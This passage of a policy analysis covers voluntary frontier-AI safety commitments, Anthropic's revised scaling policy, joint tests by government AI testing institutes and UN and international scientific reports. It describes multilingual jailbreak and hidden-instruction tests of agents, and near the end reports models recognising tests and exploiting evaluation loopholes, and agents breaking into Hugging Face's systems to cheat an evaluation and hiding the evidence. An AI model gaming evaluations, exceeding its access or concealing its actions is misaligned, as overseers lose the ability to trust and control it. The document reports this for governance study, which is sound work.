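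All three Chinese signatories are in the second row, although the British announcement had emphasized that Chinese companies were joining. Two other large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. Chinese companies do work under binding rules at home, but without a published framework from Zhipu, a foreign government cannot read what the company would do if one of its models could help somebody build a biological weapon.

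xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft. It published the final version in August 2025, six months late, and by then it had removed the specific capability thresholds that the draft contained. In July, between the two versions, xAI released its model Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests were above the draft thresholds, as Stelling and colleagues point out. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although it had undertaken to share its evaluation results.

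The Seoul summit prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. A deadline and a public list of names are a plausible reason that companies such as Naver, G42 and Cohere adopted theirs, though nobody has shown what these companies would have done otherwise.

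The British government keeps the list of signatories. Its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists its last update as February 2025, when the government added names. But private groups have been the ones to check which companies kept their commitments.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and her colleagues carried out their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from safety practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. Scores on each criterion could range from 0 per cent, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100 per cent for an exemplary provision. Firm promises scored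 higher than statements that a company "may" do something. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed every score.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54, so the shortfall comes more from what companies have chosen to promise than from limits on what is possible.

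The standard is deliberately aspirational, so a company can score 18 per cent and still have kept every commitment it signed in Seoul. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a developer would score well for a good document it ignored and badly for a terse one, even if its internal practice was good. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The signatories of the Seoul text had agreed that somebody should be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, yet every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. When they discussed stopping, most used phrases like "may consider" and left the final decision to their executives. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The companies did better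 at setting out who decides whether a model goes ahead and on what basis, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent. Their lowest scores on reducing risks were for the danger that people lose control of a model, where the median was 6 per cent and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Companies scored higher in a study of an earlier set of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on pledges they had made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. The top six, which all scored at least 66 per cent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical guidance partly to help companies keep such promises. The scores were higher partly because this study measured companies against their own pledges, which is an easier test than comparing them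 with the nuclear industry.

The researchers also found that companies that signed earlier generally scored higher. They considered whether these companies had benefited from having more time, but every company in the two main groups had had more than fifteen months. They favour the explanation that the first group already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. If so, some of the apparent compliance is a selection effect, because the companies that sign a promise first are those that find it easiest to keep. The same could well be true of Seoul, where three of the five highest scorers had a policy of this kind before the summit or, in Google DeepMind's case, at about the same time.

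xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and both weakened them in places. In February 2025, xAI promised that external red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) would test its safeguards. By August it said only that it might give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases to "may notify". Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as the ability to substantially accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling the rate seen from 2020 to 2024. The next version still referred to substantial acceleration but gave no number. It also allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the ground that the model added little to the risk competitors already posed.

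Companies that signed the Seoul commitments may revise their safety frameworks, but they promised to publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes that two of them made. On a strict reading, both companies therefore fell short of a small but definite promise, and no official body was responsible for asking them to explain.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's reports

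The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has gone further than the summits in one respect, by having an organisation collect information on how companies apply its code of conduct. The code, which lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, launched under Japan's presidency in 2023. The following year the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code, according to the UK government (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it on 7 February 2025.

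The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that companies answer structured questions about their practices and policies in areas such as risk assessment, risk management, incident reporting and information sharing. They must attest that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge and complete the form again at least every twelve months. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they may also have to supply more information between reports. The OECD asks mainly about current practices. These questions are easier to answer honestly than the ones companies were asked in Seoul about future models, and the answers are easier to compare from year to year.

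The OECD publishes the reports, and its analysts review them together. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would take part in the first round, as did Japanese firms such as Fujitsu and NEC, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The round was small, and the OECD first published reports from 19 organisations. Its analysts Perset and Fialho Esposito drew on 20, and the OECD now puts the number analysed at 25.

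However, companies vouch for their own answers, and CADE notes that the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or certification. A company that files a vague report under the Hiroshima framework can expect, at most, a request for more detail, whereas a bank that filed a false return with its supervisor would face an inspection and perhaps a fine.

The OECD's reporting scheme is voluntary, so a developer that never files a report breaks no rule. Its name is missing from a website, and readers will notice only if they know which developers to look for. The OECD could change this without a new treaty by publishing a list of frontier developers that have not reported.

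A second version of the scheme, launched on 28 May 2026, is designed to bring in more organisations, especially small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). It may well help small companies show customers that they are careful, but it adds little to what governments know about the few companies that build the most dangerous models. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will feed into the OECD's next review.

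### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of this kind, and SaferAI gave the May 2025 version its highest score. It is therefore a good test of how far a promise can be relied on when the company making it takes safety seriously.

In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publicly promised that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model could, for example, significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections, called ASL-3. If Anthropic could not apply them at once, it would use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which protection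 was missing, and pause the training of equally capable models until its security was good enough. Anthropic wrote that the policy helped to satisfy its Seoul commitments.

In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the option to lower its own protections if a competitor passed one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

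On 24 February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises a pause whenever Anthropic cannot keep risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

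The company kept its ASL-3 protections and added two forms of disclosure. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall judgement of the danger its models pose. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, in what the company called an "anti-regulatory political climate". Third, it argued that no company could meet the highest safeguards alone, citing a judgement by RAND,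 a research organisation, that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic says that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this has not happened yet.

Ambiguity is the weakest of these reasons for dropping the pledge. The old policy already required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold whenever it could not show otherwise, and the company says it did so. Ambiguous test results explain why its evidence failed to persuade other companies and governments, but not why it could not keep its own promise. The reasons for that are what it stood to lose by stopping alone and the lack of any prospect that a government would make the others stop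 too. By the company's own account, then, the American acceleration policy helped to weaken a voluntary promise as well as block new laws.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old pledge, a release without adequate safeguards would have brought heavy public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends the release anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises without disclosing more. They note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, because the policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when it covers the most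 capable models and the company has heavily redacted the public version.

They still reached a fairly positive view. They had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the footnote had made the pledge conditional from early on. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a promise it won't follow, and that the new reports should show more of its reasoning, including about models it uses only internally. They add that a company that blames a collective problem ought to campaign harder for regulation that would solve it.

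This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour but a poor one of using voluntary pledges instead of law, because it assumes that the company would probably not have kept the promise governments had most wanted from it.

### What any government could do about it

It is unclear whether Anthropic broke the promise it made in Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. Under version 3.0, it could go ahead while acknowledging that the risk from the industry as a whole was high, if its board and an external trust approved the reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with its promise. But signatories may define their thresholds by any relevant risk factor and may change their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did at length. No court has jurisdiction over a summit pledge, so none can decide which reading is right.

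Britain and South Korea had announced the commitments, but neither had any right to demand an answer. The Seoul text gives a company's home government a somewhat larger role, advising on thresholds and receiving confidential information. Anthropic's home government is that of the United States, which had spent the previous year opposing the kind of rule that would have made the pledge binding.

Legal recourse existed only where a legislature had acted. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a separate compliance document, so the state would have to rely on that document rather than the better-known policy. A government could also criticise the company or stop buying from it, but it could do either without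 a summit pledge.

Anthropic also issued four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026, according to the July edition's changelog. A company has good reasons to revise a safety policy often when the technology changes this fast, but a regulator who wanted to hold it to a promise would first have to establish which version applied at the time.

### Whether the pledges were worth having

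The best argument for the Seoul commitments is that they came quickly. The companies signed six months after Bletchley and had less than nine months to publish their safety frameworks. At the time, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. The second prediction has largely come true. SaferAI could compare twelve companies line by line because they had all written the same kind of document. Anthropic says the principles behind these frameworks helped inform the first laws on frontier AI.

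The pledges also obtained documents from developers as geographically scattered as Anthropic, Naver and G42, which would have been difficult under a national law. This advantage is smaller than the list of signatories suggests, since the pledges have yet to produce a framework from China.

The case against substituting these promises for regulation is that companies kept the easy ones much better than the demanding ones. Writing a framework takes some staff time and may improve a company's reputation. A measurable threshold is a greater commitment, because somebody may later show that the company crossed it, and few companies wrote one. Stopping work on a valuable model would be a far greater sacrifice, and the company with the highest-scoring framework has concluded that it cannot promise to do so unilaterally.

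Competition makes this worse, because several companies now make their own precautions depend on what others do. Google DeepMind compares some dangerous capabilities with those of widely available models, and Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If one developer lowers its standards, the others may then lower theirs without breaking any promise. The Frontier Model Forum replies that a company with fixed thresholds would fall behind less careful rivals. This is a reasonable concern, but it is also a reason not to rely on separate company pledges. Removing the disadvantage would require applying the same limit to every serious competitor, which the Seoul ministers might have begun to do with common thresholds. The White House Accord at least commits six American companies to the same text, but no Chinese developer has signed it.

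## The network of government AI testing institutes

Governments can hold every frontier developer to the same limit only if they measure models the same way. Since November 2024, testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union have been trying to agree on a common method. They publish datasets, scores and methods, so outsiders can judge their work more easily than a summit declaration.

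### Members and mandate

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to "advance AI safety", help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm".

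The group kept the same members but changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's stated purpose is now to build "internationally recognised approaches" for measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI, but membership gives an institute no authority over developers.

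China has never been a member of the network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the institute takes part partly to "counter authoritarian influence". An invitation to China therefore looks unlikely, and the plan to share testing practice with China is part of direct talks between the US and Chinese governments. The network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese, but none of the models it has named comes from a Chinese developer.

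Members have run three joint tests.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| Languages, first reported February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in 10 languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
| Agents, July 2025 | Unnamed models, open and closed | Fraud and leaks in 9 languages; hacking | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

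### The pilot, autumn 2024

The pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) accepted that two of the three public tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, because its members wanted to learn how to test together rather than produce new results.

On a set of school maths problems, the American team scored the model at 96.4 per cent and the Singaporean team at 89.9, although both had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they let the model write. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The British score was 94.8.

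The teams differed even more on a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The British scored the model at 73.3 and the Americans at 82.7, on a scale that combines precision and completeness. This time the gap came from different instructions to the model rather than a mistake. The Americans had spent longer refining theirs and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the British had kept theirs basic.

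These gaps would matter to a regulator. If a law had set a 90 per cent threshold on the maths test, the same model would have scored below it in Singapore and above it in the United States. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the team that put less effort into its prompts would have reached the more reassuring conclusion. Without this kind of work, the thresholds that ministers hoped to agree after Seoul would have been hard to apply consistently.

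### Ten languages

The American team had also found that Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards also weaken outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. These covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin ones on their own systems. Another model graded the responses, and people at the institutes then checked them.

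On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable response only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 8 points and the other by about 14.

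The grading model disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grader accepted the response because of the warning. This finding is useful because developers and governments increasingly rely on models to grade other models.

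Translation caused subtler problems. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. A model that complied would have failed the test even though the request was legal in Canada.

### Agents

An AI agent is a model that can complete tasks by using tools, for example to send email or run code. The third exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud, leak sensitive information or succeed at hacking. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the network's largest exercise so far.

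To test for fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Some innocent tasks led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, and others were vague enough that a careless agent could send private data to the wrong person. The better agent passed 46 per cent of the time on average and the other 23 per cent, far below the scores in the language exercise.

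An agent could also fail an innocent task by refusing it or by being unable to work the tools, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of these tasks. A low pass rate can therefore reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. Incompetence can also make an agent look safer than it is. The Canadian team found that the weaker agent did 8 points better on leaks in Farsi than in English, and suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

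The graders did worse on agent tasks than on ordinary conversation. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human checkers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both judged it harmless for an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. Even the human figures vary slightly, as the Canadian institute's chapter of the report gives one agent's English pass rate as 57.1 per cent and the French institute's chapter gives it as 60 per cent.

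In the hacking tests, the British, European and Australian teams gave two open models 119 security puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), hardly helped. The choice of puzzle set mattered more than any setting. Faults in the test environment turned up in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One puzzle, for example, gave agents the wrong name for a file. Because of these faults, the scores may understate what the models could do.

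The teams also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues report in their detailed analysis that one model got worse at high temperatures and the other was unaffected, but in their summary they swap the two models. A developer or regulator who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

The institutes say in both reports that the scores were not their main concern, and governments did learn more about testing than about any particular model. According to the institutes' descriptions, none of the exercises used an unreleased model. This made the work easy to share, but it gave members no warning of what the next generation of models could do.

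### What the network has produced in 2026

The members ran the language and agent tests under the network's old name, but the versions of the reports published in January 2026 use the new one. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since published two accounts of the network's work, without announcing a fourth joint test in either. The members have begun to write guidance instead.

In February the institutes published eight points of agreement and five open questions, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, among other things, that testers should state their objectives in advance, report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. In July they met in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best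 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses several problems from the joint tests. It advises testers to score every model in the same way but to adapt their prompts when they want to find out the most a model can do. Prompt adaptation was the source of the 2024 disagreement over the reading test. The paper also advises testers to check automated grading against human judgement. The network has thus taken a technical question from a first experiment to written advice, which the summits failed to do with their thresholds. It helps that the same institutes keep meeting and that one of them now coordinates the work.

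### How the network outlasted the change in American policy

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. In May 2026, NIST removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and researchers, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By the autumn, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed an executive order requiring agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

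Britain also renamed its institute in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The change fits the government's earlier complaint that the Paris declaration avoided harder questions about national security.

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, at a meeting that the American center hosted. The official explanation is that the new name reflects the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The British institute had already dropped the word, and the US government had removed it from its own institute's name, but neither country's announcement of the network's new name says that Washington asked for the change.

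Measurement appeals to a government that wants faster adoption, because customers are more likely to buy tested systems. It also gives Washington influence abroad, and a government that dislikes foreign rules has good reason to help write the methods that other countries' testers will use. NIST wrote that the February consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", using the center's initials at the time, and the July guide builds most notably on a NIST draft.

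The network therefore survived the change of policy, but American participation narrowed. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the two later exercises, although the hacking tests used puzzle software that the American center had prepared. Trump's return may not be the only reason, since the network first reported the language exercise only three weeks after he took office.

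### What went with the word "safety"

The word "safety" in a body's name is not a reliable sign of what it works on. The network's first exercise tested school maths, although its title still included "safety" at the time. When NIST dropped the word from its consortium's name, its release also announced that it was restarting a group on chemical and biological security. A regulator needs good measurements before it can enforce a threshold, whatever the body that produces them is called.

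The July guide's contents are better evidence that something was lost. The guide covers automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and advises evaluators on choosing and running existing ones. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results, and it leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model really helps people do something dangerous, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Ministers in Seoul had named two severe risks, help with weapons and evasion of human oversight. To assess those risks directly, testers would mainly need the kinds of study that the guide omits.

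The network says that it may cover these subjects later and points to other bodies' guidance on some of them, so the omissions may be temporary. It chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them. But one of the five open questions from February is harder to explain this way. The members and the companies they consulted had not settled whether evaluators should use "risk models", meaning accounts of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. In 2024 the members had described minimising harm as their purpose, but they now treat the connection between a test and a harm as something on which testers may reasonably disagree.

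The institutes' stated reasons for their work have also changed. The guide opens with the need to "build trust and support confident adoption". Adoption and safety often call for the same test, but a tester trying to reassure customers can stop once a product works reliably, while one looking for catastrophic risks has to keep trying to make it fail.

### Access, and what a finding can compel

The institutes can test any model already on the market, but they generally need the developer's agreement to test one before release, when a warning would be most useful. Most of the companies that promised early access at Bletchley were slow to provide it. A government can also block access, as the Trump administration did for a time with foreign testers, even though Britain and the United States belonged to the same network. The network's published aims give members no right of access to another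 country's models and no procedure for complaining.

The language exercise shows that access alone does not let the institutes compel developers to act. The institutes had all the access they needed and found that jailbreaks succeeded about half the time in some languages, but this did not oblige Mistral AI or Google to fix the weakness, reply to the report or tell their users. The institutes advised that developers "could" expand training and testing in other languages. They named the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but did not say which had produced which scores, so a customer in Nairobi or Tokyo cannot tell which one to worry about.

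The work had some influence on practice. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of frontier developers, links to it in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for biological, chemical and similar dangers in several languages. Good technical work can spread this way without legal force, but only to companies that are interested in it, and nobody can say how many have changed a model as a result.

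A testing body without legal powers exerts pressure mainly by publishing, and the American center has stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported in November that Congress began asking in August why the center no longer released its reports on how safely particular systems performed. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has no permanent head. The last one resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lasted only days. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

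The White House has been similarly secretive about its own testing scheme. On 3 August it announced that it had completed the voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, as Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. In a July paper for the network, the Canadian institute made a case for keeping some details of hacking tests secret. But six months earlier, the United States and the other members had agreed that testers should explain their methods and make their results repeatable, an agreement the network had no means of enforcing.

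The Associated Press compares the institutes' work with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. The AI institutes can now run something like the crash tests, but most of them have no part in prescribing standards.

The European Commission is the clearest exception. Its AI Office belongs to the network and was one of the three teams that ran the hacking tests, and the Commission can also enforce the AI Act against developers. According to the network's July guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Companies can use that code to show they comply with the Act, so the quality of a test can have legal consequences in Europe. This supports the Commons committee's view that talks work best as a complement to law.

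The French institute published a paper in July on what testers should do when time and money are short. It advised them to start by asking what decision a test will inform, who will make it and which results would change it. A regulator in Brussels can answer those questions, but no official in London or Washington has the statutory power to stop a release because a model failed a test. The most important decision there, whether to release the model, is still the developer's.

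## Scientific reports commissioned by governments

Few governments can test frontier AI models. Even many advanced economies lack the expertise, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts the United Nations appointed in February 2026. An older project, the International AI Safety Report, does similar work at the request of the governments that met at Bletchley Park. Both projects collect existing research and explain it to officials, but don't test models themselves. They do this in the hope that governments will find it easier to act if they are working from the same facts.

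### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the report meant to provide it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The team came to think AI was advancing "far too fast" for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, and published shorter updates that October and November. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit later that month.

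Governments contribute through an advisory panel. For the second edition, 29 countries, including China, each nominated an expert, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that these nominees provided "technical feedback only". The independent writers had full discretion over the text and used the feedback where they thought it appropriate. The writers make no policy recommendations and state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A country can therefore nominate an expert and still reject everything in the report. The British institute provides much of the secretariat, so the series depends a good deal on one government's continued interest.

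The second edition reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Early access to a model is less useful to a testing institute if the model behaves differently during tests.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies themselves decided how much uncertainty justified adding safeguards.

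The International AI Safety Report (2026) also found that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. In the launch announcement, the report's team instead mentioned tasks of "multiple hours". The two figures are compatible, since agents sometimes finish much longer tasks than they can finish reliably, but an official who read only the announcement would have got a very different impression. Both figures were bound to become outdated quickly. In July, the UN panel cited a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months.

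The International AI Safety Report, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, aims to help policymakers with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not say which mistake is worse, so a government that prefers to accelerate AI can find some support in it for delaying regulation.

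### The missing American nominee

The United States is not among the countries that nominated an expert in 2026, although the 2025 edition named the US Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final one. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) counted 30 countries on the advisory panel in November, one more than in February 2026, which would fit a late American withdrawal. Reports that Washington withheld its backing therefore appear to be correct, but its reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the findings, or it may have been leaving international projects in general, as it left the World Health Organization that January.

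The practical loss is modest, because backing the report means little more than nominating someone who may comment on it. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped write the second edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied reviewers. The political loss is larger, because the United States no longer has a nominee whose job is to read the drafts and raise disagreements with the authors.

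### How the UN appointed its panel

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments can discuss the panel's findings. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning investigative journalist from the Philippines. According to Newsday, Guterres said the panel's work would let all member states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

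On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions, including a state-owned bank. In the UN's account of the meeting, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

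The panel assesses existing research and has no power to regulate. The resolution that created it excludes military uses of AI. Its members make no policy recommendations, a choice that Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, describes as a way to keep the work from becoming politicised. But the American worry about where the panel might lead had some basis. After the vote, Spain's representative, speaking for the two countries that had steered the resolution through the Assembly, said that AI requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". The vote did not keep Americans off the panel, and two serve on it alongside two members from China.

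### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. The panel warned above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It attributed part of the problem to developers' control of the evidence, since developers design most of the safety tests and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

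This also limits the panel, which has no right to demand a company's records and so can report only what companies, academics and testing institutes have already disclosed. In terms of the four functions of a safety law, the panel makes existing disclosures easier to use but cannot obtain new ones.

The members write that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. They also cannot say with confidence whether gains on individual tasks will raise productivity across an economy, or what will happen to jobs.

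The panel reviewed more than 40 types of governance instruments at companies, in countries and in international bodies, and found little evidence of how well they work in practice. This is the most awkward gap for legislators, because the panel can tell them that developers' safeguards are inadequate but can't yet say which law would improve them.

The panel also takes up the idea of an evidence dilemma, citing the International AI Safety Report, but puts more weight on the danger of waiting. Governments should not treat agreement between the two bodies as independent confirmation, because Bengio leads both and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the report.

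The panel may publish short briefs between its annual reports, and it issued the first on 21 September. The brief covered an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. According to extracts in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel found that the agents had "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned". They were trying to cheat on an evaluation and went to great lengths to hide the evidence. Several layers of protection failed at once, including network isolation and monitoring.

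*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It treats this as a greater concern than the more obvious problem of neglected basic cybersecurity, because future agents might understand a safeguard and plan around it. "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling," it says. The paper does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

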